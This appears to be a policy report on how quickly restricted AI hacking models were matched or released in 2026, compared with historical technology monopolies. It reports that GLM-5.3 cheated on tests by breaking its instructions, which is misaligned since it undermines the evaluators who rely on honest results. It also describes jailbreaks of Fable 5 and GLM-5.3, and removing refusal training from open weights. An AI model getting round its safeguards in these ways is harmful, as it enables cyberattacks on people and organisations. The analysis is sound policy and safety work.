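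Both models surprised the British testers at AISI, which had estimated in February that the length of the cyber tasks AI models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. Both were well above that trend. Two companies made the jump within weeks of each other, so it probably came more from methods and computing power that both had than from any secret of Anthropic's. Radar had several inventors in the 1930s for much the same reason.

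OpenAI divided access differently, releasing GPT-5.5 to the public and offering verified security professionals more permissive access, including a version called GPT-5.5-Cyber. Some researchers told RUSI they did not understand what kind of access they had. By June, OpenAI and Anthropic were both choosing which defenders could use the strongest tools. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) called this a new centre of power in the industry.

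### Public release and the order of 12 June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. It refused requests to find flaws in a program and passed them to Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model, the company's head of product management told Reuters (South China Morning Post, *Anthropic opens powerful Mythos AI model to public*, 2026). The same day, organisations that already had Mythos Preview got Claude Mythos 5, with some of the safeguards lifted (Axios, *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, 2026). Both new models cost less than half as much to use as Mythos Preview.

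Three days later, at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department ordering it to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to tell which users were foreign, so within hours it shut both models off for everyone, including the approved defenders who had access to Mythos 5.

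The dispute was over a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets a model to ignore its safeguards. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives both accounts. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said that a trusted partner of both sides, reportedly Amazon, had got past Fable 5's safeguards, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. He said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable. Anthropic said the tester had found only a few minor flaws, which the government already knew about and which other public models, including GPT-5.5, could also find.

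The full evidence is not public, so it is hard to say who was right about the danger. But if GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws, stopping Fable 5 alone would have done little to hinder attackers, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other companies' models.

The government had never before used export controls to cut off access to an AI model. Rozenshtein thinks it probably relied on rules that count showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as exporting it. Those rules fit a model's weights best, but Anthropic's customers never receive the weights. They use the model by sending requests to Anthropic's computers, and export law has not traditionally covered foreigners' remote use of American software. The House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend the law to such use.

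In the 1990s Netscape could sell a browser with strong encryption in the United States and a version with weaker encryption abroad. Anthropic had no second version ready, so an order aimed at foreigners also cut off Americans. Woodward and Rogoyski stress the effect on allies, whose companies and government users lost the models without warning and had no contractual remedy.

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a limited group of organisations it had approved. In the same week it asked OpenAI to release its next model, GPT-5.6, only as a limited preview, according to Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks*. Fable 5 became available again on 1 July, after 19 days.

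An executive order of 2 June also set up a voluntary scheme in which developers would show certain models to the government before any other trusted partner. A classified threshold determines which models the scheme covers. RUSI's main objection is that outsiders cannot see the criteria, whereas the European Union's powers to examine models are set out in a published law. The directive, issued ten days after the order, made it harder for a company to believe it could safely decline a voluntary request.

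### Who can use the models now

The current models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, are the same model with different safeguards. Mythos is more permissive, mainly in biology and cybersecurity (Mowshowitz, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Anthropic therefore now decides how much of the same model each user may use, rather than who gets the better model.

Since 6 October it has sorted security professionals into three tiers, which Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes:

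| Tier | Examples of permitted work | Who can apply | Maximum users | Target time for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malicious software, checking whether a reported flaw is real | Organisations and individuals | No default limit for organisations | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Breaking into systems with the owner's permission, writing exploits | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks, but currently longer |
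| Specialized Access | Attacking critical systems such as power grids, with permission, to test them | Organisations | 25 | None |

An individual applying for Defense Access needs government-issued photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. The higher tiers require background checks on staff and evidence of past security work. Anthropic and the US government jointly review applications for Specialized Access, the tier that the original Glasswing members moved into. Applicants in every tier must normally let Anthropic keep records of their use so it can look for misuse.

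Some customers benefit from Mythos but cannot use it directly. In August Anthropic began running Mythos 5 inside Claude Security, a tool that scans a customer's code, lists the flaws and suggests repairs. The customer sees the list but cannot give the model instructions, so cannot ask it for an exploit. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (Anthropic, 2026) argues that most of the risk comes from direct access. That is plausible, although a list of flaws would still help a thief who had copied somebody else's code. The tool is meant only for code that the customer owns.

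### When each kind of exclusivity ended

Anthropic's own use began in February, and the public learned of the model in April, so the table counts from both.

| End point | Reached by | Time since February | Time since 7 April |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival closed model with similar test scores | GPT-5.5, by 30 April | 2 to 3 months | About 3 weeks |
| Rival closed model as good at writing exploits | Not by 11 June, on Epoch AI's index | More than 3 months | More than 2 months |
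| Public use with safeguards | Fable 5, 9 June | About 4 months | 9 weeks |
| Public use of another developer's model with weak safeguards | GLM-5.3, late August | About 6 months | Under 5 months |
| Public use of Anthropic's model without safeguards | Not by 5 December | About 10 months, still running | 8 months, still running |

If GPT-5.5 counts as a match, the public got access with safeguards earlier, because OpenAI had already released that model publicly. In that case, Anthropic's monopoly and the public's wait both ended in April, and Fable 5 mattered mainly to Anthropic's own customers.

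Z.ai, a Chinese company, also had a very short period of vetted-first access for its open-weight model GLM-5.3. On 14 August it said it would hold back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). It used the time for safety tests with vetted security partners and then released the weights to everyone, as *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes. Anthropic says GLM-5.3 nearly matches Mythos at writing exploits, so a strict reader could say that the end point had not quite been reached in August.

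From the start, companies without Mythos could search their own code for flaws with ordinary models. Phil Venables, a former head of security for Google's cloud business, told Axios that they would still find "a ton of vulnerabilities" that way. In one batch of 18 flaws in curl, a program that moves data across the internet, the security company Aisle found six using a mixture of models, and Mythos Preview found one. Mythos's lead was mainly in exploiting flaws. Defenders need that ability less than attackers do, though it helps them check that a suspected flaw is real.

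### What people predicted at launch

The best-known forecast came from Logan Graham, who led the Anthropic team that tests its models for dangerous abilities. He told Axios on 7 April that other companies would release models with similar abilities in six to 18 months. The Council on Foreign Relations noted reports that OpenAI was about six months behind Anthropic.

GPT-5.5 arrived within the month, though Epoch AI's index gives some support to the view that it was not truly similar to Mythos Preview. Even by Anthropic's own reckoning, Graham's range started slightly too late. Its earliest date was 7 October, but on 29 September Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote for Anthropic, in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, that models like Mythos Preview "have now arrived".

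Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark made a looser forecast a week after the launch. Semafor's *Anthropic co-founder* (2026) reports him saying that Mythos was "not a special model", that other companies would soon have comparable ones, and that open Chinese models would have the same abilities within 18 months. He was right about the direction, and about Chinese models if having "nearly" the same abilities counts, but a defender who planned for the full 18 months would have had less than five months.

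### How access spread beyond the list

Schappert (2026) reported in *Mythos access by Discord group reveals real danger of AI-powered hacking* that a group on the chat service Discord had gained unauthorised access to Mythos by 24 April, 17 days after the launch. This was less serious than a theft of the weights, because Anthropic can close an account.

Attackers can also lie about what they are doing. In 2025 a group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state used the company's coding tool against about thirty organisations by telling it that the work was defensive testing, as Woodward and Rogoyski recount. An identity check makes that harder, but it does little if an approved user then sells the account. This may be why Anthropic requires approved users to replace their access keys at least every seven days.

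However, Anthropic approved most of the new users. On 2 June it added 150 organisations, including power, water and healthcare companies, to the original 50 or so. NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency also got access, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). The August tools reached business customers, and the October tiers reached individuals. Access went from invitation only to an application form in six months.

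Amodei says Anthropic lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" because of the restrictions. He was answering a critic of the company's safety record, so he had reason to emphasise the sacrifice, but Anthropic clearly did give something up by keeping its best model from most paying customers for four months.

### What defenders did with the time

Defenders found flaws much faster than they fixed them. At launch, software makers had patched only about 1 per cent of the flaws Mythos Preview had found, according to 80,000 Hours' *How scary is Claude Mythos?* (2026). A week later, Goldman's *Anthropic's Mythos reveals a growing security gap* (2026) described this imbalance as the main problem.

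Glasswing's members had found more than 10,000 flaws by the time Fasano and colleagues wrote in September. At the launch, Anthropic said that software makers had already repaired the flaws it described in OpenBSD, Linux and the video program. For many other flaws, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters calculated from the details, and promised to reveal the details once the flaws were fixed. The hash lets the company prove later what it knew in April without revealing the flaws to attackers.

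A company can speed up the search for flaws by paying for more computing, but somebody still has to confirm that each flaw is real, fix it without breaking anything else, and persuade users to install the new version. Volunteers maintain many open-source programs. In August Anthropic set up a $35 million fund, paid in credits for using its models, partly to help such projects with repairs.

Epoch AI found signs of more activity at large companies. The 21 organisations it studied publicly recorded 142 per cent more serious flaws in April than the 2025 baseline, and 262 per cent more in May. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, said the latest models had done a year's worth of testing in under three weeks. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, rated Mythos Preview as highly as elite human researchers, though the model had found no new kinds of flaw.

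It is less clear that Mythos itself was responsible. Anthropic was paying for up to $100 million of searching, and an older model with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws. The curl program is a useful test because its developers had already used several AI tools on it. Mythos Preview reported five problems in curl, but four were false alarms and the other was a minor flaw. The lead developer saw "no evidence" that the model found more advanced problems than the earlier tools had. But curl is among the most carefully checked programs in the world, so the model probably had more to find elsewhere.

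Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) reported that by May some security professionals thought the early fears were exaggerated. A quiet month was weak evidence either way, because few attackers had such a model. The British tests are more informative. They showed that Mythos Preview could break into poorly defended systems, but AISI had not yet tried it on simulated networks with active monitoring. AISI recommended regular security updates, strict access controls and thorough logging. According to Verizon figures cited by Axios, hackers exploited a software flaw in only about a quarter of the previous year's attacks on companies with fewer than 1,000 employees. For most such companies, installing existing updates and securing their accounts was probably a better use of the head start than hunting for new flaws.

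## How quickly open-weight models match restricted ones

Restricting a closed model achieves little once anyone can download another model that does the same things. In 2026 the leading open-weight models were usually two to seven months behind closed ones at release, depending on the model and the test. They were further behind at the most dangerous part of hacking, writing an exploit that takes full control of a machine, until Z.ai's GLM-5.3 closed most of that gap in August.

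### Measuring the lag

To measure the lag, researchers usually take a new open-weight model's score on a test, find the first closed model that scored at least as well, and count the days between the two releases.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long open-weight models took to match closed ones on a general index of ability from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337, on 4 November 2026. The first public closed model to reach that score was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, on 1 September, 64 days earlier. Amazon published the weights of its Ergo model, which scored 323, on 1 December, 175 days after Fable 5 reached that score on 9 June.

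The lag of open models on this index has not clearly shrunk since 2024. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind that year, DeepSeek-R1 was later 130 days behind, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in July 2026.

Defenders need to know how long an ability stayed out of open models. For Fable 5's general ability, the wait was 148 days, from 9 June until Kimi K3.1 Pro passed Fable 5's score on 4 November, unless another open model did so sooner. This number differs slightly from the lag at release. Closed models reached lower levels of ability earlier, so the lag at release is only the shortest wait among the levels that a new open model is the first open model to reach.

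The lag also grows between releases. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the best open model, but by then it was 93 days behind.

### The British tests

A general index is a poor measure of hacking ability. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) measured it directly for two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro.

AISI gave the models 70 narrow tasks, each testing a skill such as finding a flaw or working out what a compiled program does. It rated 18 as suitable for a technical person with little security experience. Another 25 called for one to three years' experience, 19 for three to ten, and 8 for more than ten. Each model had five attempts at each task.

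GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released in February, at all four levels of difficulty. V4-Pro was comparable to Opus 4.5, which was five months older. A finer reading of the same chart in Import AI (2026), the newsletter of Anthropic's Jack Clark, placed V4-Pro between Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, released in August 2025. The usual method counts from the release of the first closed model that did at least as well, so it gives V4-Pro a lag of five months, even though V4-Pro had only just passed GPT-5's level, which was about eight months old.

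AISI also ran both models on The Last Ones, the 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network that Mythos Preview had been the first to complete. AISI estimates the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, finishing about level with Opus 4.5, which is just under seven months older than GLM-5.2. AISI gave these results less weight because it has only a few simulated networks. A model may also stall because it loses track of a long plan, even if it has the hacking skill for the next step.

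AISI concluded from these results that open models were 4 to 7 months behind, compared with 6 to 10 months for those released between January and September 2025. The new range fits GLM-5.2 better than V4-Pro. On the simulated network, V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, a closed model seven months older that was not among the best at hacking even when new. V4-Pro therefore lagged by at least seven months on that test. The gap probably narrowed, but the evidence comes mainly from GLM-5.2.

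CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also found that GLM-5.2 was about as good at hacking as Opus 4.6, which put it about four months behind. Overall, it was closer to GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, which put it about six months behind.

AISI warned that its result did not predict whether future open models would match the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro had caught up only with closed models from before that jump.

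### Kimi K3 and the hardest step

Moonshot released Kimi K3 through its own service on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested the model together and published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* on 23 July 2026.

The main test was ExploitBench, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built from 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. For each flaw, the model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes it, then builds the most powerful exploit it can. It scores points for up to 16 milestones. The early ones include reaching the flawed code and crashing the program. Later ones include reading and changing the program's memory and controlling the order in which it runs instructions. The hardest is *arbitrary code execution*,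 which means making the program run any code the attacker chooses.

*China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2 per cent, while the leading American models averaged 76.2 per cent. The gap was wider for arbitrary code execution, which Kimi K3 did not achieve on any of the 41 flaws and the American models achieved on an average of 20. On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and the American models reached step 28.5.

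Only a week or so later, Kimi K3's weights came out with a lag of 95 days on Raschka's general index. A model can be about three months behind on average and much further behind on the hardest skill because average scores include many tasks that both models find easy. CAISI rates models on a scale where a lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. Suppose two models are 400 points apart:

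| Task | Stronger model's odds | Stronger model succeeds | Weaker model's odds | Weaker model succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 99 to 1 | 99% | 9.9 to 1 | 91% |
| Hard | 1 to 1 | 50% | 0.1 to 1 | 9% |

The difference in ability is the same in both rows, but on the easy task it hardly matters.

Small differences in models' success rates at each step also compound over a long attack. A model that completes each of 32 steps 98 per cent of the time will finish 52 per cent of its attempts (0.98³²), while one that does so 93 per cent of the time will finish only 10 per cent. The real steps vary in difficulty, and according to TechInformed the later ones need longer sequences of actions and more specialist knowledge.

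Kimi K3 completed the simulated attack in one of ten attempts. If one success is enough, an open model matched Mythos Preview's achievement in a little over three months. But Kimi K3 was still less reliable than the best public closed models, which succeeded in six or seven of ten attempts.

Irregular, a private testing firm, found a similar pattern in *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. Kimi K3 was much better than GLM-5.2 at sustaining a long attack, but it had no confirmed successes on the firm's hardest set of problems.

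### GLM-5.3 reaches the Mythos level

The July results were out of date by August, when Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 with an ExploitBench score of 54.4 per cent (ChinaTechNews, *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3*, 2026).

| Model | Weights | ExploitBench score | Tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Open | 21.4% | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 | Open | 24.4% | UK AISI and CAISI |
| Kimi K3 | Open | 32.2% | UK AISI and CAISI |
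| Opus 4.8 | Closed | 38.1% | CAISI |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | 40.7% | CAISI |
| GLM-5.3 | Open | 54.4% | Z.ai |
| Mythos Preview | Closed | 57.2% | CAISI |
| Leading American models, July average | Closed | 76.2% | UK AISI and CAISI |

GLM-5.3 was within three points of Mythos Preview. GLM-5.2's score differed by three points between two official tests, so a gap of that size between different testers may mean nothing. Z.ai released the weights in late August, less than five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. This near match arrived within AISI's range of 4 to 7 months, though AISI had good reason not to promise a match.

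Outside tests support the claim that GLM-5.3 was a large advance. Japan's AI Safety Institute found in October that its ability to write exploits was more than double its predecessor's, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). In tests by Irregular, it completed three of 13 simulated multi-stage attacks at least once. That was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model, though still behind the leading models, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

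Axios reported that GLM-5.3 beat both Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, but trailed both on ExploitBench. GLM-5.3 had nearly reached the level of April's restricted model, while the best closed models had moved well past it.

Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic used simple techniques to get past Z.ai's safeguards on GLM-5.3 between 64 and 100 per cent of the time. The same techniques did not work on Anthropic's own safeguarded models. Anthropic has a commercial interest in that comparison, but AISI also points out that anyone who has a model's weights can often reverse the training that makes it refuse requests.

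### A developer that held back

Moonshot chose to make Kimi K3.1 Pro worse at hacking before publishing its weights. According to the company's account, summarised in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the model's ability to find and exploit flaws rose steadily during training. Moonshot traced this to security material in the general training data and security tasks among the model's practice exercises. It removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

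Moonshot measured the effect by comparing the trimmed model with a version trained on all the data. The test used recently disclosed flaws in software such as Linux. Each model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to achieve arbitrary code execution. The full version succeeded on 90.5 per cent of the tasks and the trimmed version on 81.0 per cent. The trimmed version failed twice as often, but it still outperformed Kimi K3.

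Moonshot said it did not want its open weights to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). The company also says its new Kimi model is behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. If every open developer kept to that gap, defenders would have a minimum of about three months before open models caught up. But Moonshot wrote the test behind this comparison and has not released it, so outsiders cannot check the result. Someone with enough computing power could also retrain the published weights on security tasks.

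Chinese developers had only just begun to take such steps. When Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks, the AI governance researcher Gabriel Wagner told Baptista and Chen that he knew of no earlier case of a Chinese company publicly citing safety as the reason for a delay. In October the Chinese government proposed export controls that would ban AI technology for generating malicious software and restrict AI tools for finding flaws. If the final rules cover published weights, they could lengthen the lag much more than Moonshot's filtering did.

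### Why followers catch up

Developers who trail the leaders can build on the leaders' published research and on one another's open weights. They also know what is possible. Mythos Preview showed in April that a model could write complex exploits by itself, much as Hiroshima showed that a country could build an atomic bomb.

Catching up also costs less than leading, because a developer that already has a good base model can make a large advance without paying for a new one. Abdullahi reports in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* that Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 two months after GLM-5.2 and made the improvements by further training the same underlying model. Moonshot's Kimi blog likewise describes K3.1 Pro as Kimi K3 with much more of this later training.

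Distillation is another shortcut, and it does not require the leader's weights. The follower sends the leading model many questions, saves the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The leader has already paid to learn how to produce good answers, so the follower pays only to collect and copy them. The leader can try to prevent this by blocking accounts that send suspicious numbers of questions, or by hiding the steps its model took to reach an answer.

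The Decoder suggested that distillation might explain why Kimi K3 trailed so far at writing exploits. One plausible reason is that closed models refuse most requests for exploits, so a follower has few answers to copy. This is a guess, since the joint assessment did not examine how Moonshot trained the model. Even if it is correct, refusals did not hold followers back for long, since GLM-5.3 was much better at exploits within weeks. A model can practise writing exploits without copying another model, because a computer can check whether each one worked. Moonshot also credits its own data and exercises for K3.1 Pro's ability.

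### Why measured lags can mislead

A model's score depends partly on *elicitation*, the effort testers put into getting good work out of it. AISI did not tune its set-up for the open models and thinks it probably underestimated them slightly. AISI also found that a later version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, twice as often as the first version. The open models' lag behind Mythos Preview therefore depends on which version they are compared with.

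Developers can also tune a model to well-known tests, deliberately or by letting test questions into the training data. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on standard programming tests, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on its own private programming test. GLM-5.2 was 12 points behind Opus 4.8 on a popular public test and 19 points behind on the private one. The public gap may be smaller partly because strong models all score near the top of that test, but the difference still suggests that public scores make the lag look shorter than it is.

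A model may also cheat on tests, as GLM-5.3 did when it broke its instructions to reach correct answers in some of Irregular's tests (Pogorelec, 2026: *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*). Such scores overstate the skill the test was meant to measure, but that is less reassuring about the danger, because a real attacker has no reason to follow the rules either.

Unreleased models make the true lag longer than the measured one. Raschka counted only publicly available closed models and noted that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. GLM-5.3's lag, for example, is longer if measured from February, when Anthropic first had Mythos-class models.

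Reliability matters less to an attacker who can afford to keep trying. A model that succeeds in 10 per cent of attempts has a 65 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries. AISI calculated that, at list prices, a full attempt at its simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The simulated network had no defenders. Repeated attempts would be riskier on a real one, where defenders might notice the early failures.

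The British and American institutes also switched off the closed models' safeguards for their comparison to measure the models' full capabilities, but the public gets these models with safeguards on. GLM-5.3 was months behind the leaders, but it may still have been the most useful model available in August to an attacker who could neither pass an identity check nor get past the safeguards.

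## The durations compared

In nine past cases, the first rival took a median of about four years to match a technology that one government held, and the public waited a median of about ten. Individual cases run from 75 days to more than 81 years. With so few cases, judging even two or three dates differently can move the medians by years.

### Nine cases

The table gives the years from the holder's first working version to each end point, with the shortest time to replication first.

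| Technology and holder | Start | Replication | Countermeasure or workaround | Public availability | What ended exclusive use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Window (Britain) | July 1943 | October 1943: 0.2 | Within weeks | End of 1945: 2.4 | Germany already had the idea; later, release |
| Satellite photography (US) | August 1960 | Spring 1962: 1.7 | Concealment, no clear date | 1986: 26 | A Soviet programme; later, French sales |
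| Two-stage hydrogen bomb (US) | November 1952 | November 1955: 3.0 | None | Still running: 74+ | Soviet scientists' own work |
| Cipher now called RSA (GCHQ) | November 1973 | April 1977: 3.3 | None | April 1977: 3.3 | Independent rediscovery |
| Atomic bomb (US) | July 1945 | August 1949: 4.1 | None | Still running: 81+ | Soviet industry, helped by spies |
| Accurate GPS (US) | March 1990 | By 1995: 5 | By 1995: 5 | May 2000: 10.1 | Differential GPS; later, release |
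| EternalBlue (NSA) | Early 2012 or before | April 2017: 5+ | March 2017: 5+ | April 2017: 5+ | Theft |
| Cavity magnetron (Britain) | February 1940 | April 1945: 5.2 | September 1943: 3.6 | 1947: 7 | Capture; later, release |
| Differential cryptanalysis (IBM and NSA) | 1974 or before | 1990: 16 | None known | 1990: 16 | Independent rediscovery |

Several entries involve a judgement. The GCHQ entry counts from Cocks's note, because counting strictly from working use would give zero. The satellite entry uses pictures with 10-metre pixels, and the GPS entry treats Russia's GLONASS as the rival. A method or exploit counts as publicly available once somebody publishes it, even though using EternalBlue on another person's computer is illegal.

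This comparison leaves out radar as a whole, because no country ever had it alone, and American export controls on encryption, because they restricted a method already in print. The military GPS codes and thousands of American patent secrecy orders are still in force, but neither has a single start date to count from.

### The medians

The times to replication are 0.2, 1.7, 3.0, 3.3, 4.1, 5, 5, 5.2 and 16 years. The median is 4.1 years, the time for the atomic bomb.

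The times to public availability are 2.4, 3.3, 5, 7, 10.1, 16 and 26 years, plus two unfinished cases at more than 74 and more than 81. The median is 10.1 years, for GPS. The unfinished cases' final lengths will not affect the median, because both are already longer than every finished case. An average would rise every year that either technology remained unavailable to the public.

Measuring until the public gained access, rather than until the first rival did, makes the period of exclusive use about fifteen times longer for satellite photography but doesn't change it for either cryptographic secret. Academics rediscovered and published both secrets, so the first rival and the public got them at the same time. When the first rival was another government, it also kept the technology to itself, and the public had to wait until someone sold or released it.

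Some of the dates have reasonable alternatives. Counting the magnetron from its first flight over Germany gives 2.2 years and lowers the median for replication to 3.3 years. Counting GCHQ's lead from Ellis's idea gives 6.4 years and raises the median to 5 years. Using every alternative that shortens a period, including nine months for the first Soviet bomb that used fusion and zero years for radar, lowers the median to about 2 years. The median is therefore between about two and five years.

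The median time to public availability stays at 10.1 years if the satellite row uses Landsat's coarse pictures, which became public after 12 years, but it rises to 16 if GCHQ's cipher counts as public only in 2000, when American companies could export it freely.

### A yearly rate

One way to turn these durations into a forecast is to assume, as the RAND study did for exploits, that exclusive use has the same chance of ending in any year. The nine times to replication add up to 43.5 years, so the rate is 9 endings / 43.5 years, or 0.207 a year. At a constant rate λ, the chance of lasting at least t years is

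S(t) = e^(−λt).

For two years that gives e^(−0.414), or 66 per cent.

| | First rival | Public | Public, leaving out the two bombs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endings | 9 | 7 | 7 |
| Years observed | 43.5 | 225 | 70 |
| Endings per year | 0.207 | 0.031 | 0.100 |
| Chance of lasting six months | 90% | 98% | 95% |
| Chance of lasting two years | 66% | 94% | 82% |
| Cases that did last two years | 7 of 9 | 9 of 9 | 7 of 7 |

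Nine endings are too few to estimate the rate precisely. Even if the rate were constant, a 95 per cent confidence interval for the first rival would run from 0.09 to 0.36 endings a year. That would put the chance of exclusive use lasting two years between 48 and 83 per cent.

The assumption is also wrong. If the rate were constant, about two of the nine replications would have come between 3 and 5¼ years after the start. Six did. Splitting the record by age shows the same thing:

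| Age of the advantage | Replications | Years observed | Replications per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 3 years | 2 | 22.9 | 0.09 |
| 3 to 5¼ years | 6 | 9.9 | 0.61 |
| Over 5¼ years | 1 | 10.8 | 0.09 |

These age bands were chosen after looking at the data, which exaggerates the contrast between them. But there is good reason to expect some contrast, because a rival that has to build a reactor or a radar cannot finish in the first year however hard it tries, and becomes likely to finish once the work is well advanced. Assuming a constant rate therefore overstates the risk early on and understates it later. A constant rate suits events that can happen at any time, such as a stranger finding a software flaw by chance. At a constant rate, and with RAND's estimated average life of 6.9 years, an exploit has a 93 per cent chance of lasting six months and a 75 per cent chance of lasting two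 years.

The rate also fails for public availability, but for a different reason. The two bombs account for 155 of the 225 years and neither has become publicly available, so including them cuts the rate by more than two-thirds. The resulting rate implies that half of all advantages stay out of public hands for at least 22 years, about twice the actual median. It fits neither the technologies that reached the public within a few decades nor the bombs, which governments intend never to release.

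### What goes with a long or short period

Determined rivals acquired technologies that needed scarce materials or very expensive equipment at least as quickly as the others. The atomic bomb, the hydrogen bomb and spy satellites took 1.7 to 4.1 years to replicate, all at or below the median. The same three have the longest waits for public availability. A superpower could pay for enrichment plants and rockets, but most companies and smaller states could not, or could not do so without other governments noticing. Scarcity and expense therefore did little to delay the second holder, though they kept the total number of holders small for decades.

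The number of rivals matters less than how close they are to finishing. Ord points out that all five major powers of the Second World War attempted an atomic bomb. Only one had succeeded when the war ended, and the next took another four years. Several countries were at a similar stage with radar in the mid-1930s, and none of them got an exclusive period.

Proof that a technology works should help rivals match it sooner, and it clearly did for the Soviet bomb, which became Stalin's first priority only after Hiroshima. The effect is less clear across all the cases. Rivals knew, or soon learned, that the bombs, Window, the magnetron and accurate GPS worked, and exclusive use of those five lasted a median of 4.1 years. Among the three technologies that were completely concealed, exclusive use lasted 3.3 years for GCHQ's cipher, 16 for differential cryptanalysis and at least 5 for EternalBlue.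 Concealment prolonged exclusive use only while outsiders had no reason of their own to look.

Using a technology against an enemy gave rivals a sample to copy. How quickly they copied it depended on what they had recovered. Window's foil strips took 75 days, and a radar built around the magnetron took 27 months. Differential cryptanalysis, the longest-lasting secret in the table, left no sample to copy.

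Commercial demand and the holder's own decisions mainly affect the last end point. The holder released three of the seven technologies that reached the public: Window, the magnetron and accurate GPS. Outsiders opened up three more through their own work, and thieves published EternalBlue. The holder released its three when its needs changed, for example because the war ended or regional jamming became possible. Demand did not guarantee quick public access. Customers wanted satellite pictures, but even coarse commercial ones were unavailable until somebody paid for a satellite.

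Nine cases are too few to separate six explanations, because almost any pattern will fit some of the cases by chance. Scarcity holds up best as an explanation of how long the public waited, and difficulty of copying as an explanation of how long the first rival waited. Both explanations are also plausible without the data in the table.

### Published military inventions

Larger samples can test some of this. The best quantitative study is Schmid's *The Diffusion of Military Technology* (2017), which tests whether military inventions spread more slowly than civilian ones. Most scholars had thought they did, because defence work involves secrecy, export controls and a single customer. Schmid took every invention filed from 2006 to 2010 by the 35 organisations with the most military patents, including Boeing, Raytheon and the US Navy. Of these 17,735 inventions, 2,112 were military.

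Schmid measured an invention's spread by how many later patents cited it. The average invention had 2.3 citations, and 43 per cent of inventions had none. Schmid then used a regression to compare military and civilian inventions that were similar in breadth, in the size of their technical field, and in the number of countries where their owners had patented them.

Military inventions received about 3 per cent fewer citations, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The figures imply a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 11 per cent fewer to 6 per cent more, which rules out a large gap. Without the American patents, the shortfall was about 10 per cent, which was also not statistically significant. Patents owned by government agencies were cited no less often than those owned by companies.

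Schmid suggests that defence money may pay for unusually versatile inventions, whose wide usefulness makes up for the barriers around them, but did not test this explanation. The economist Vernon Ruttan had earlier argued that military funding sped up the development of computers, semiconductors and the internet.

The result is weaker evidence about exclusive use than it first appears. The sample leaves out inventions under secrecy orders, because a patent has to be public before anyone can cite it. The citations may come from the same company or an ally, and a citation does not mean that anyone has built a working weapon. Gross's study of secret wartime patents fills part of the gap, and it found little leakage before their release. Together, the two studies suggest that secrecy slows the spread of an invention, while being military does not slow it much by itself.

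### Why complex weapons are harder to copy

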